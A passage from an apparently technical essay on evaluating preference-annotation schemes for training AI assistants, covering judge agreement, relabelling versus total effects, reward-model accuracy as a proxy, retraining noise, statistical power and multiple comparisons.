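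The check compared a trained model with an untrained one, so it doesn't show that judges and people would agree about a 54% win. A judge that favours one side by five points still picks the right winner when the true win rate is 71%, but it might not when the rate is 54%.

Defenders of AI judges reply that human studies are usually too small to detect small differences between models. With the 150 pairs, the 95% interval for the human-majority win rate was about 66% to 76%, which is narrow enough to confirm a gain that large. If the win rate were near 50%, with the same share of ties, the interval would extend about six points either side, so a true win rate of 54% would look like no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a team would need about 730 comparisons if people called 40% of them ties, or about 1,200 if they had to pick a winner each time.

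At the label prices Lambert gives, 1,200 choices would cost from about $1,200 to somewhat over $12,000. That may be too much for a small academic project, but it's modest for a company about to move its whole labelling budget to a new scheme.

People also disagree with each other. The three annotators called ties on 34%, 39% and 47% of the pairs. Random disagreement widens the interval without favouring either model, so more comparisons can make up for it. A preference that most raters share is harder to deal with, because adding more raters who share it only makes the estimate of that preference more precise. AlpacaFarm's raters, for example, favoured longer answers.

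If the people who labelled the training data also judge the finished models, a model that has learned their habits has an advantage. A team should therefore recruit different people as judges and avoid simply giving them the new scheme's guidelines. These judges should compare the two arms head to head.

### What checkable tasks add

Blind raters can still prefer a confident mistake, which a task with a known answer can detect more directly. Such tasks can also reverse the ranking of two kinds of feedback. Weng and colleagues trained the same model with several versions of the reward, keeping the prompts, settings and training budget fixed. WritingBench uses an AI judge to score writing, while IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer follows exact instructions.

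| Feedback used in training | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 58.7 | 56.1 |
| Overall score only | 53.2 | 64.6 |
| Rubric only | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| Rubric and overall score | 58.4 | 65.7 |
| Rubric, overall score and program checks | 59.3 | 69.2 |

On WritingBench, the Skywork reward model beat the overall score by 5.5 points and came within a point of the best version. On IFEval, it lost to the overall score by 8.5 points and left the model slightly worse than before training. A team that looked only at WritingBench, the judged benchmark, would have had little reason to use anything beyond the Skywork model.

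IFEval favors the last version, however, because the program checks used in its training reward the same kind of exact requirement that IFEval tests. That probably explains some of its 3.5-point lead over the version without program checks. To guard against direct copying, Weng and colleagues compared their 12,999 training prompts with the test prompts and removed 27 that overlapped.

The more serious objection is that fixed benchmarks miss much of what feedback is meant to change. Suppose a team moves to 5-point ratings so that annotators can reward a kinder tone or a clearer admission of doubt. We wouldn't expect this to raise multiple-choice accuracy, so requiring every labelling gain to appear there would reject schemes that work. It makes more sense to require a rise only in the abilities the new labels were meant to improve, and no fall in other abilities beyond a margin set in advance.

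Even that weaker requirement needs a large enough test. With intervals like those on SOS-Bench, and treating the two models' scores as independent, a team could measure a difference in world knowledge to within about 0.7 points, but a difference in instruction following only to within about 5. The team could therefore find "no significant drop" in instruction following even if the model had lost several points, so it should publish the interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin.

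## The case for changing only the labels

If people prefer the new model in a blind comparison and it does no worse on checkable tasks, the team has good evidence that the model is better but still doesn't know whether the labels are the reason. A new feedback scheme often comes with new prompts, newer responses or another round of tuning, and any of these can improve a model. Researchers who care most about attribution therefore want an experiment that changes only the annotation and keeps the prompts, responses, number of pairs and training algorithm fixed.

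### Six ways of scoring responses

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment. They started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions from examples but had no preference training yet. They collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 open models, including Tulu itself, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score four responses per prompt from 0 to 9. They then used the scores to build preference pairs and trained Tulu on those pairs with DPO, using the same settings every time.

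The six schemes differed only in their instructions to the annotator. In the simplest, Llama scored one response at a time with no guidance. In the other five, it scored two responses side by side. Some of these added general guidelines, some required an explanation before the scores, and the most elaborate added a checklist of questions written for each prompt. All six used the same prompts and the same number of pairs, so the amount of data could not explain any difference in results.

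He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second annotator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and then with prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives the average over five benchmarks, each on a 100-point scale. Three averages in the last two columns are corrected here because the published values don't match the benchmark scores behind them.

| How the annotator scored responses | Main experiment | Qwen as annotator | UltraFeedback prompts |
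|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 | 34.03 | 34.03 |
| One at a time | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Side by side | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Side by side, guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Side by side, explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Side by side, guidelines and explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Side by side, guidelines, explanation and checklist | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

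Most of the improvement came from doing preference training at all. In the main experiment, even the worst scheme gained 6.3 points over the starting model, and the best gained only 3.1 points more than that. A team that compared its new model only with the starting model would credit the scheme with all 9.4 points.

Scoring one response at a time beat plain side-by-side scoring by 2.0 points in the main experiment. Nearly half of that lead came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 test questions and an AI judge. But one-at-a-time scoring also came first on both benchmarks with checkable answers, Eurus and LiveBench, in all three experiments, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on AI judges.

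He and colleagues report no repeat runs, seeds or error bars, so each score appears to come from a single training run. The two extra experiments partly make up for this. One-at-a-time scoring came first and the checklist came last in all three experiments. If the six schemes were equally good, the experiments would agree on both first and last place only about once in 900 tries. They share a starting model and test questions, so they aren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the top and bottom places. The order of the other four looks much less reliable, since asking for an explanation came second, second and fifth. The size of the winner's lead is also uncertain, because picking the best of six single runs tends to exaggerate it.

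The poor result for checklists may not apply to rubrics in general. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than the annotator, wrote these checklists. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, and training on them worked better than training on an overall score.

### The pairs changed too

He et al. fixed the number of pairs but not the pairs themselves, which depend on the scores. Two responses with equal scores can't form a pair, and a rule that requires a certain gap between scores will select different responses when the scores change. A new scheme can therefore change the training data without reversing any judgement.

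Their other experiments used Llama's scores and one-at-a-time scoring throughout and varied only which pairs went into training. Training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points gave an average result 5.4 points higher than training on pairs that differed by 4 or more. Pairs in which the preferred response scored at least 8 beat pairs in which it scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. Both differences are larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six annotation schemes.

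The source of the responses also matters. In one set of runs, each pair contained one response from Tulu and one from another model. When either could be the preferred response, the trained model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When the other model's response was always preferred, it averaged 15.9, slightly below the 16.9 that Tulu scored before training. Even if every label in the second case was correct, training kept lowering the probability of Tulu's own answers. A feedback scheme that happens to favour one model's style could move the data partway towards that case. It could also change the length of the preferred responses, since average length in the pool ranged from 261 tokens (word pieces) for one model to 1,002 for another.

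He and colleagues also added their improvements one at a time, using 14,000 pairs for each model:

| Change | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.03 | – |
| Ordinary preference data, scored side by side | 40.37 | +6.34 |
| One-at-a-time scoring | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Better choice of response pairs | 44.61 | +2.46 |
| Better choice of prompts | 45.68 | +1.07 |

Changing the annotation accounts for about a third of the 5.3-point gain over ordinary preference data. That share could differ if the changes were made in another order, because choosing better pairs might make the scoring method matter more or less. He et al. report only this order.

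A theoretical result in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The paper studies a team that can generate many responses but can collect only a fixed number of labels. In its model, every pair is labeled by the same Bradley–Terry process, so label quality can't explain any difference in results. Han, Goyal and Ma proved upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible one, and both bounds depend on which pairs the team labels. In their experiments, choosing pairs to shrink this gap consistently beat common selection rules. Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from a different method, which selected pairs repeatedly during training, so it's still harder to know which pairs to choose than to show that the choice matters.

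### Total effect and relabelling effect

The question "Does the new scheme help?" can therefore mean two things. Let Q(P, L) be the quality of a model trained on pairs P with labels L, and let A and B be the old and new schemes.

- The total effect is Q(P_B, L_B) − Q(P_A, L_A). Each scheme produces its own pairs and its own labels.
- The relabelling effect is Q(P, L_B) − Q(P, L_A). Both models train on the same pairs, and only the choice of winner can differ.

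Here is how the two can come apart on a single prompt. Suppose the team pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

| Response | Length | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 400 words | 8 | 8 |
| X | 300 words | 7 | 7 |
| Y | 350 words | 6 | 4 |
| Z | 100 words | 3 | 5 |

The old scheme trains the model to prefer W to Z, and the new one trains it to prefer W to Y. Relabelling would change nothing, because both schemes rank W above Z and Y. But the old pair compares a long answer with a very short one, which could teach the model to prefer longer answers, while the new pair's answers are similar in length.

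Now suppose this happens across the whole dataset in the 54% example. The team trains two extra models, one for each missing combination of pairs and labels, and measures every win rate against the old model:

| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs | 50% | 51% |
| New pairs | 53% | 54% |

The total effect is 4 points and the relabelling effect is 1 point. The total effect is enough if the team only wants to know whether to adopt the new scheme and keep its current pairing rule. The team needs the relabelling effect to know whether the new judgements are better in themselves, or whether they would help another team that chooses its pairs differently. If the new pairs help because they are closer in length, the team could select such pairs directly and keep its old labels, which would be cheaper and might give most of the gain.

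A relabelling experiment has to leave out any pair labelled a tie under either scheme. This can remove much of the difference between two formats. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison of ratings with direct choices, for example, most mismatches involved ties, not opposite winners. A small relabelling effect would therefore not show that the new format is useless.

### Ratings and choices for the same responses

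HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset that Wang and colleagues released in 2024, is an earlier attempt at a matched comparison. Each annotator rated two responses on a 5-point scale and then chose between them, so both sets of labels come from the same annotators and cover the same prompts and responses. But because annotators chose just after rating, the two sets are probably more alike than they would be if separate groups had produced them. The correlation between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90.

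Because the best reward models from the two formats were nearly level on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues concluded that the format doesn't matter very much. But they also used each kind of label to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO, after converting the ratings into pairs, and there the formats came apart:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
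| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 | 8.22 |
| Ratings converted into pairs | 32.6 | 47.7 | 8.61 |
| Direct choices | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |

The 7.8-point gap on AlpacaEval is about 3.6 times its standard error, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain it, although that standard error doesn't cover chance differences between training runs. Each model was tuned over the same range of training settings, which is fairer than forcing one setting on both if noisier labels need gentler training. The best settings turned out to be the same for both. The choice-trained model still did worse on Arena Hard than the model it started from, so training with the better of two annotation schemes doesn't necessarily improve on the starting model.

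This comparison measures a total effect too, because ties remove different pairs from each dataset. Based on the published percentages, about 12% of prompts gave a winner only by direct choice and about 7% only by rating. Running DPO on only the pairs that the two formats share would show how much of the 7.8 points comes from the labels, but nobody has yet reported that result.

*AIR* favours scoring responses one at a time and HelpSteer2-Preference favours direct choices, but the two experiments tested different things. In the side-by-side schemes in *AIR*, an AI gave two scores instead of making a choice, and the ten-point scale probably produced fewer ties than a 5-point one would. The new scheme used by the team with the 54% win, 5-point ratings converted into pairs for DPO, is almost exactly the losing arm in HelpSteer2-Preference. If the team's annotators are people, that is a good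 reason to doubt the 54% until the team has repeated the experiment.

### Judging labels without training the assistant

Training an assistant for every candidate scheme takes a lot of compute, so teams look for a measure that takes less. One option is to train a reward model on the labels and test how often it picks the right response on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that a Bradley–Terry reward model takes 8 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight H100 chips) to train, compared with 16 for DPO and 50 to 64 for reinforcement learning. If the annotator is itself a model, a team can test it directly on the benchmark without any training.

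The shortcut failed in *AIR*, which compared labels from two models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0 on RewardBench and ranked 40th on its leaderboard, while a specialised reward model from Skywork scored 94.3 and ranked first. Both models scored the same kind of response, one at a time. The assistant trained on Llama's labels did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

Part of the problem may be RewardBench itself. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, mostly from prompts that no earlier benchmark had used. The same Skywork model scores 75.3 on it. They also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for outside developers' models than for their own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

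A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in some uses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. This use is close to what the benchmark tests, since in both cases the reward model ranks a few finished responses and nobody trains on the result.

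Benchmark scores predicted results much less well when the reward model was used to train the assistant. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The worst reward models produced worse assistants, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark did about equally well. Some high-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they started from a model whose later training differed from the assistant's. Llama 3.1 Instruct was one such model, even though it shares a base model with Tulu. Results also fell sharply when the reward model had learned from different prompts. A labelling team may therefore raise reward-model accuracy by a few points without improving the assistant.

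Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are for the responses the assistant usually gives. They measure this by the variance of the reward over those responses, and prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

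(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose an assistant gives a good answer half the time and a fair one half the time, and almost never gives a terrible one. One reward model scores these 0.51, 0.50 and −1. It ranks them perfectly, but the variance of its scores over the usual answers is only 0.000025. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5. It wrongly ranks the terrible answer above the fair one, but its variance is 0.25, or 10,000 times larger. The minimum training time is therefore about 22 times longer with the perfectly accurate model. A reward model's variance can also be high for one assistant and low for another, so no single ranking of reward models will suit every assistant.

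The second model's mistake does little damage because the assistant almost never gives the terrible answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this and shows that some mistakes even help. An assistant can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it already gives often, so scoring that answer too low can push it towards a better one. The paper also introduces accuracy measures that count harmful mistakes more heavily. These usually predicted the trained assistant's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

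Both theories concern reinforcement learning. In basic DPO, the distance between scores can affect training only through the choice of pairs, as in *AIR*.

Earlier experiments had raised doubts about whether more accurate reward models train better language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones, but it used small reward models and a single question-answering dataset, so it's weak evidence about current assistants.

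In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant with each of two reward models that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two reward models scored within 0.6 points of each other on three accuracy benchmarks. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even as its reward rose. RRM-32B more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as the response's formatting. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts had reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

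Lai and colleagues found that, across all their reward models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the assistant's average score, while a measure that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. However, the analysis seems to cover just seven reward models, and without RRM-32B the published scores give a correlation for accuracy of about 0.65 to 0.81. In that small sample, accuracy tracked ordinary differences reasonably well but did not predict the one serious failure. The reasoning measure also depends on another AI judge, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them.

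Researchers are trying to close the gap between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the trained assistant's performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which calls this the "proxy gap", reports a higher correlation with the results of both best-of-n selection and PPO than other benchmarks. But even a perfect measure of the reward model would leave out the effect of the training method. Wang and colleagues trained the same initial assistant with the same reward model using two reinforcement learning algorithms, and scored 58.6 on Arena Hard with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE.

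Reward-model accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting clearly bad labels before a team spends money on training, but it can't show that one reasonable scheme beats another. To show that, the team has to train the assistant under both schemes, with the method it plans to use.

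## The case for measuring chance variation first

A team that trains the assistant under both feedback schemes must still decide how many times to train it under each. If another seed would have moved the old model's score by 3 points, a 4-point lead for the new model is weak evidence about the labels, even when both schemes used the same prompts, responses and settings. Some researchers therefore want the team to first retrain the old recipe on the same labels with a new seed, measure how far the score moves, and only then compare schemes.

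### Four sources of noise

Four things can move a win rate without any change in the annotation scheme:

- Test prompts. The 805 AlpacaFarm instructions are one sample of what people might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different result.
- Response sampling. An assistant normally chooses each word partly at random, so it writes a different answer each time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next word, removes most of this variation.
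- Judge calls. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, cite evidence that a judge can change its verdict on the same answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make it repeatable.
- Retraining. The same recipe produces a different model with each seed, and the resulting spread in scores is retraining noise.

With one trained model per arm, the variance of the measured win rate (the square of its standard error) is roughly

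T + (P + R/m + J/(m·k)) / n

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of response pairs per prompt, and k is the number of judge calls per pair. T, P, R and J are the variances due to retraining, prompts, responses and judge calls. A larger test set shrinks every term except T. A team that tests two models on a million prompts will be almost certain which one the judge prefers, but it won't know how another pair of training runs would have turned out.

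### The standard error of a win rate

When every verdict picks a winner, the standard error of a win rate p over n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 54% win rate over 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.76 percentage points, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, is 50.6% to 57.4%. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 2% of the time. Ties narrow the interval slightly, because a tie counts as half a win, which is close to the average. If 20% of the verdicts were ties, the interval would be 50.9% to 57.1%.

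If each prompt gets one new pair of responses and one verdict, this standard error already includes the randomness in responses and judge calls, and P, R and J add up to p(1 − p), or about 0.248. If the new model's chance of winning has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, P is 0.09 and R and J make up the remaining 0.158. Generating five response pairs per prompt, each judged once, would then narrow the interval from ±3.4 points to ±2.4. Unlimited repeats would only narrow it to ±2.1, because the prompts stay the same.

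The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If they come in groups of g related prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (g − 1)·ρ

Suppose the 805 prompts were 161 requests, each in five versions, with a correlation of 0.3 between results for versions of the same request. The factor would be 2.2, and the interval for the 54% win rate would widen to 48.9–59.1%. A clustered standard error makes this correction from the data. It adds up each group's deviations from the overall average before squaring them, so related prompts that deviate in the same direction count as one large deviation.

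Repeated runs on the same prompt also form a group. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to do machine learning engineering and ran each finished model ten times on each of 25 tasks. The best model succeeded in 69.2% of its 250 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of about plus or minus 6 points. If runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be about plus or minus 13 points. All 250 runs used the same trained model, so they cannot measure retraining noise.

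When a team scores two models separately, for example by accuracy on a benchmark, it should subtract one score from the other prompt by prompt and use the standard error of those differences:

√((s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / n)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores and r is their correlation across prompts. Hard prompts tend to lower both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of prompts the team needs. A head-to-head verdict compares two answers to the same prompt, so it is paired from the start.

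Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, show how much pairing can reduce uncertainty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on rubrics that an AI judge kept revising, and measured its win rate against GPT-4.1 on the same 300 prompts each time. The win rate rose by 10 points in the last third of training. Their paired interval for this gain ran from 5 to 17 points, a width of 12 points, whereas treating the two measurements as separate samples would give a width of about 16. They used a bootstrap with 10,000 rounds, each of which drew 300 prompts at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference.

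### The same recipe, trained three times

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they report that they spent several weeks treating disappointing accuracy as a data problem and built five more training sets to fix it. They then trained one version of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the required final line |
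|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any measured effect of data or recipe, and it overturned five conclusions already written down. One of the smaller effects came from a test of data quality. Training on the 15,607 best-structured reasoning examples scored 69.5, and training on the same number chosen at random scored 69.0. The predicted gain was more than 2 points.

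The standard deviation across the three seeds is 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points. The largest effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used to plan for more seeds was 6.3 points. Two runs of an identical recipe would differ by at least that much nearly a third of the time.

This was supervised training on written-out reasoning, with no preference pairs, and the score was accuracy on questions with known answers. The bad run also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. In 41% of its answers, the model left out the final line that the scoring program looks for, so part of the lost accuracy was probably a formatting problem. The typical length of the model's reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words across the same three seeds, so the amount of noise depends heavily on what a team measures.

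Occasional failures make small experiments especially misleading. Suppose one run in three fails in this way, although three runs are far too few to establish that rate. If a team used the same scheme in both arms and trained three models per arm, the arms would have different numbers of failures about two-thirds of the time, and each extra failure would lower an arm's average by about 2.5 points.

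One accuracy difference did survive, a 6.9-point gap across 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008) between those trained with and without a second phase that mixed in ordinary instruction data. Those models also differed in other ways, so a team can get some of the replication it needs from runs it is already doing for other reasons.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs follows from the standard error. If each arm has n trained models whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The observed difference counts as significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. But it will scatter around the true difference, Δ, so for it to pass that threshold 90% of the time, Δ has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out:

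Δ ≥ (1.96 + 1.28) · σ · √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use:

n ≥ 2 · (3.24 · σ / Δ)²

With σ at 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per arm. Detecting 3.2 points takes about 40, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. They could not do enough runs for either.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, makes the same calculation for models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. With a standard deviation of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99. These figures assume 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, so the formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 and gives about a quarter fewer runs than at 90% power.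 At 90%, the 5-point difference would take about 21 runs per arm and the 2-point difference about 131.

The table applies the formula to both sets of assumptions and to two smaller spreads.

| True difference | σ = 4.4, 90% power | σ = 5, 80% power | σ = 2, 80% power | σ = 0.5, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 17 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 points | 26 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 points | 46 | 44 | 7 | 1 |
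| 2 points | 102 | 99 | 16 | 1 |

The first two columns are almost the same because the smaller spread in one offsets its higher power. The larger problem is that a team usually has a very poor estimate of σ. Three runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points are compatible with a true σ anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point difference could therefore take anywhere from 3 runs per arm to about 400.

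The σ in the formula has to come from separate training runs because, as Verma points out, variation between checkpoints of one run and error from a small test set measure different things. Reducing σ can also take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut σ by about two-thirds, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to six or seven.

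### Why some studies find almost no spread

Other experiments report much less retraining noise. When Li and colleagues retrained their model with three seeds, all three runs ended with a win rate of 45.0%, and at earlier checkpoints they differed by at most a point. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) compares ordinary better-or-worse labels with a method that uses graded scores, which is close to the kind of change this team wants to test. The standard deviations across three seeds were 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the graded scores brought gains of about 4 points. With noise that small, one run per arm would be enough.

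Differences in training may explain part of the contrast. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually make small adjustments to a model that can already answer questions, and many methods penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. Mohsin and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0000005 in the second phase, and Li and colleagues used 0.000001, while the Greek models trained at 0.0002. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the Greek experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and normally needs larger steps. But some of those weights start out random, so the seed can also affect the result through them. The Greek models also used a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each word through only a few of the model's components, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this amplifies the noise.

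The scoring method may matter just as much. A model that leaves out a required final line can lose many points on an automatically marked test, but a judge comparing two essays may hardly notice that the line is missing.

There are also reasons to doubt the smallest spreads. Two models with the same true ability will still get different questions right. If they disagree on a share d of n questions, their scores will typically differ by about √(d/n). Mohsin and colleagues state that each of their mathematics tests has 150 problems. Two models that disagreed on 10% of those would typically differ by 2.6 points, yet a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds implies that separately trained models typically differed by less than one problem. The published scores don't fit the stated test size either. One greedy pass over 150 problems can give 64.0% or 64.7%, but not the 64.2% reported for one starting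 model. The description of the test must be incomplete or wrong, so these spreads are weak evidence.

The three retrained models in *CARE* all got the same result, which is surprising for the same reason. The paper's main run, a separate model, reached 47%. Including it gives a standard deviation of 1 point, which is still small but easier to believe.

Three seeds can also miss an occasional failure. If one run in three fails, three runs have a 30% chance of including no failures, and if one in ten fails, the chance is 73%. In the online DPO experiments by Oh and colleagues, one of three Llama runs failed. Even their Gemma-2B runs, which averaged 53%, had a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

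Published spreads for post-training range from almost nothing to about 5 points, with worse results when a run fails. A team can't safely borrow a figure from someone else's model, training method and test, so it has to measure its own.

### Retraining noise and the 54% win

The team in the running example has one model per arm, so it has no estimate of its retraining noise. Suppose that retraining either arm while keeping the other fixed would move the win rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. Independent variances add, so the total standard error is

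√(1.76² + 2² + 2²) = 3.33 points

The 95% interval becomes 47.5% to 60.5%, so the team can no longer say which scheme is better. The next table shows how more prompts or more training runs would change this interval if the measured win rate stayed at 54%.

| Models per arm | Test prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ignoring retraining noise | 805 | 50.6% to 57.4% |
| 1 | 805 | 47.5% to 60.5% |
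| 1 | Unlimited | 48.5% to 59.5% |
| 3 | 805 | 49.3% to 58.7% |
| 3 | 2,415 | 50.2% to 57.8% |
| 8 | 805 | 50.0% to 58.0% |

With one model per arm, no number of prompts would be enough. Three models per arm and three times as many prompts work slightly better than eight models per arm on the original prompts, because by then prompt sampling is the larger source of error. The table slightly overstates the error by assuming that testing extra models on the same prompts does not reduce prompt noise, but understates it by treating the 2-point spread as known. A team that estimated the spread from three models per arm would have to replace 1.96 with about 2.8 for the retraining part of the error.

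Most teams can't afford eleven or forty runs per arm, and a company can't train its largest model eight times to settle a question about labels. But three runs for each of two arms would take only 96 node-hours, at the 16 per run that Wang and colleagues report for DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. A team that can't afford even that can still repeat the old recipe once or twice. This won't give a precise estimate of the noise, but it could show that the old recipe's score sometimes changes by 4 points between identical runs.

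Retraining noise matters only for some decisions. If the team is deciding which of its two existing models to release, the interval of 50.6% to 57.4% is the right one, at least for the judge's preference. The wider interval applies when the team is deciding how to collect its next hundred thousand labels, because those labels will train a new model.

### The best of several schemes

All these intervals assume that the team tried one new scheme. If it tried several and reported the best, part of the winner's lead is probably luck. Suppose six schemes are equally good, and their measured scores are normally distributed around the same mean with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will be about 1.27σ above that mean.

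| Equal schemes tried | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 6 | 1.27σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |

If scores vary between retraining runs with a spread of 2 points, the best of six identical schemes would appear 2.5 points better than average. In *AIR*, the best of six schemes scored 1.9 points above their average. Luck alone would produce that lead with a spread of only 1.5 points, although the same scheme also came first in both repeat experiments.

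Tuning creates the same problem. *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant of DPO with two adjustable settings and reported that it scored up to 9.19% higher than DPO on MT-Bench. That figure comes from the best of five combinations of these settings in one experiment, which scored 7.48 against 6.85 for DPO. The five averaged 7.33, a gain of 7.0%. All five beat DPO, so choosing the best one probably didn't create the improvement, but it made the improvement look larger.

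Small test sets make selection even more misleading. Verma describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two question sets of about 36 questions each. On 500 questions from each set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. With 36 questions, the 95% interval extends about 16 points either side of the score, so the highest-scoring of several checkpoints will often be the one that happened to get easy questions.

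Picking the best of several schemes also raises the risk of a false positive. If a team compares five new schemes with the old one and none really differs from it, the chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level is about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the five needs a p-value below 1%. The 54% win has a p-value of about 2% before accounting for variation from retraining, so it would fail the corrected test if the 5-point ratings were one of five schemes the team tried.

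If all five new schemes are compared with the same baseline model, the tests won't be independent, because an unlucky training run for the baseline would make every new scheme look good at once. A sensible design gives the baseline more runs than each new scheme. With five new schemes, the most efficient ratio is √5, or a little over two baseline runs for each run of a new scheme.

A correction for multiple comparisons can't make up for too few seeds, though. Mohsin and colleagues made 21 comparisons between graded and ordinary labels, so the correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.24%. They report p-values below 0.01% for all 21. With three paired runs, a t-test gives a p-value that low only if the average gain is about 100 times its standard error. For a 4-point gain, the gain's standard deviation across seeds would have to be just 0.07 points. If the two arms' scores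 varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the p-value would be about 0.7%, which is below 5% but above the corrected threshold.

The most reliable remedy is a second experiment. The team picks its favourite scheme from the first experiment, trains new models under that scheme and the old one with new seeds, and compares them on prompts it didn't use to make the choice. It uses only the second result to estimate the gain. If the six schemes were equal, the winner's expected lead would fall from 2.5 points in the first experiment to zero in the second.

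## Does the judge favour one of the two models?

A second experiment guards against luck, but not against a judge that favours the new model, because the same judge will favour it again. The judge's mistakes cancel out only if it is as accurate when people prefer the new model as when they prefer the other one. Otherwise, the mistakes help one model more than the other, which is called differential judge error.

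It doesn't take much of this to produce a 54% win. As before, let q₁ be the judge's accuracy when people prefer the new model, B, and q₀ its accuracy when they prefer the old one, A. If people split evenly between the models, the judge will pick B on a share of prompts equal to

½ + (q₁ − q₀)/2

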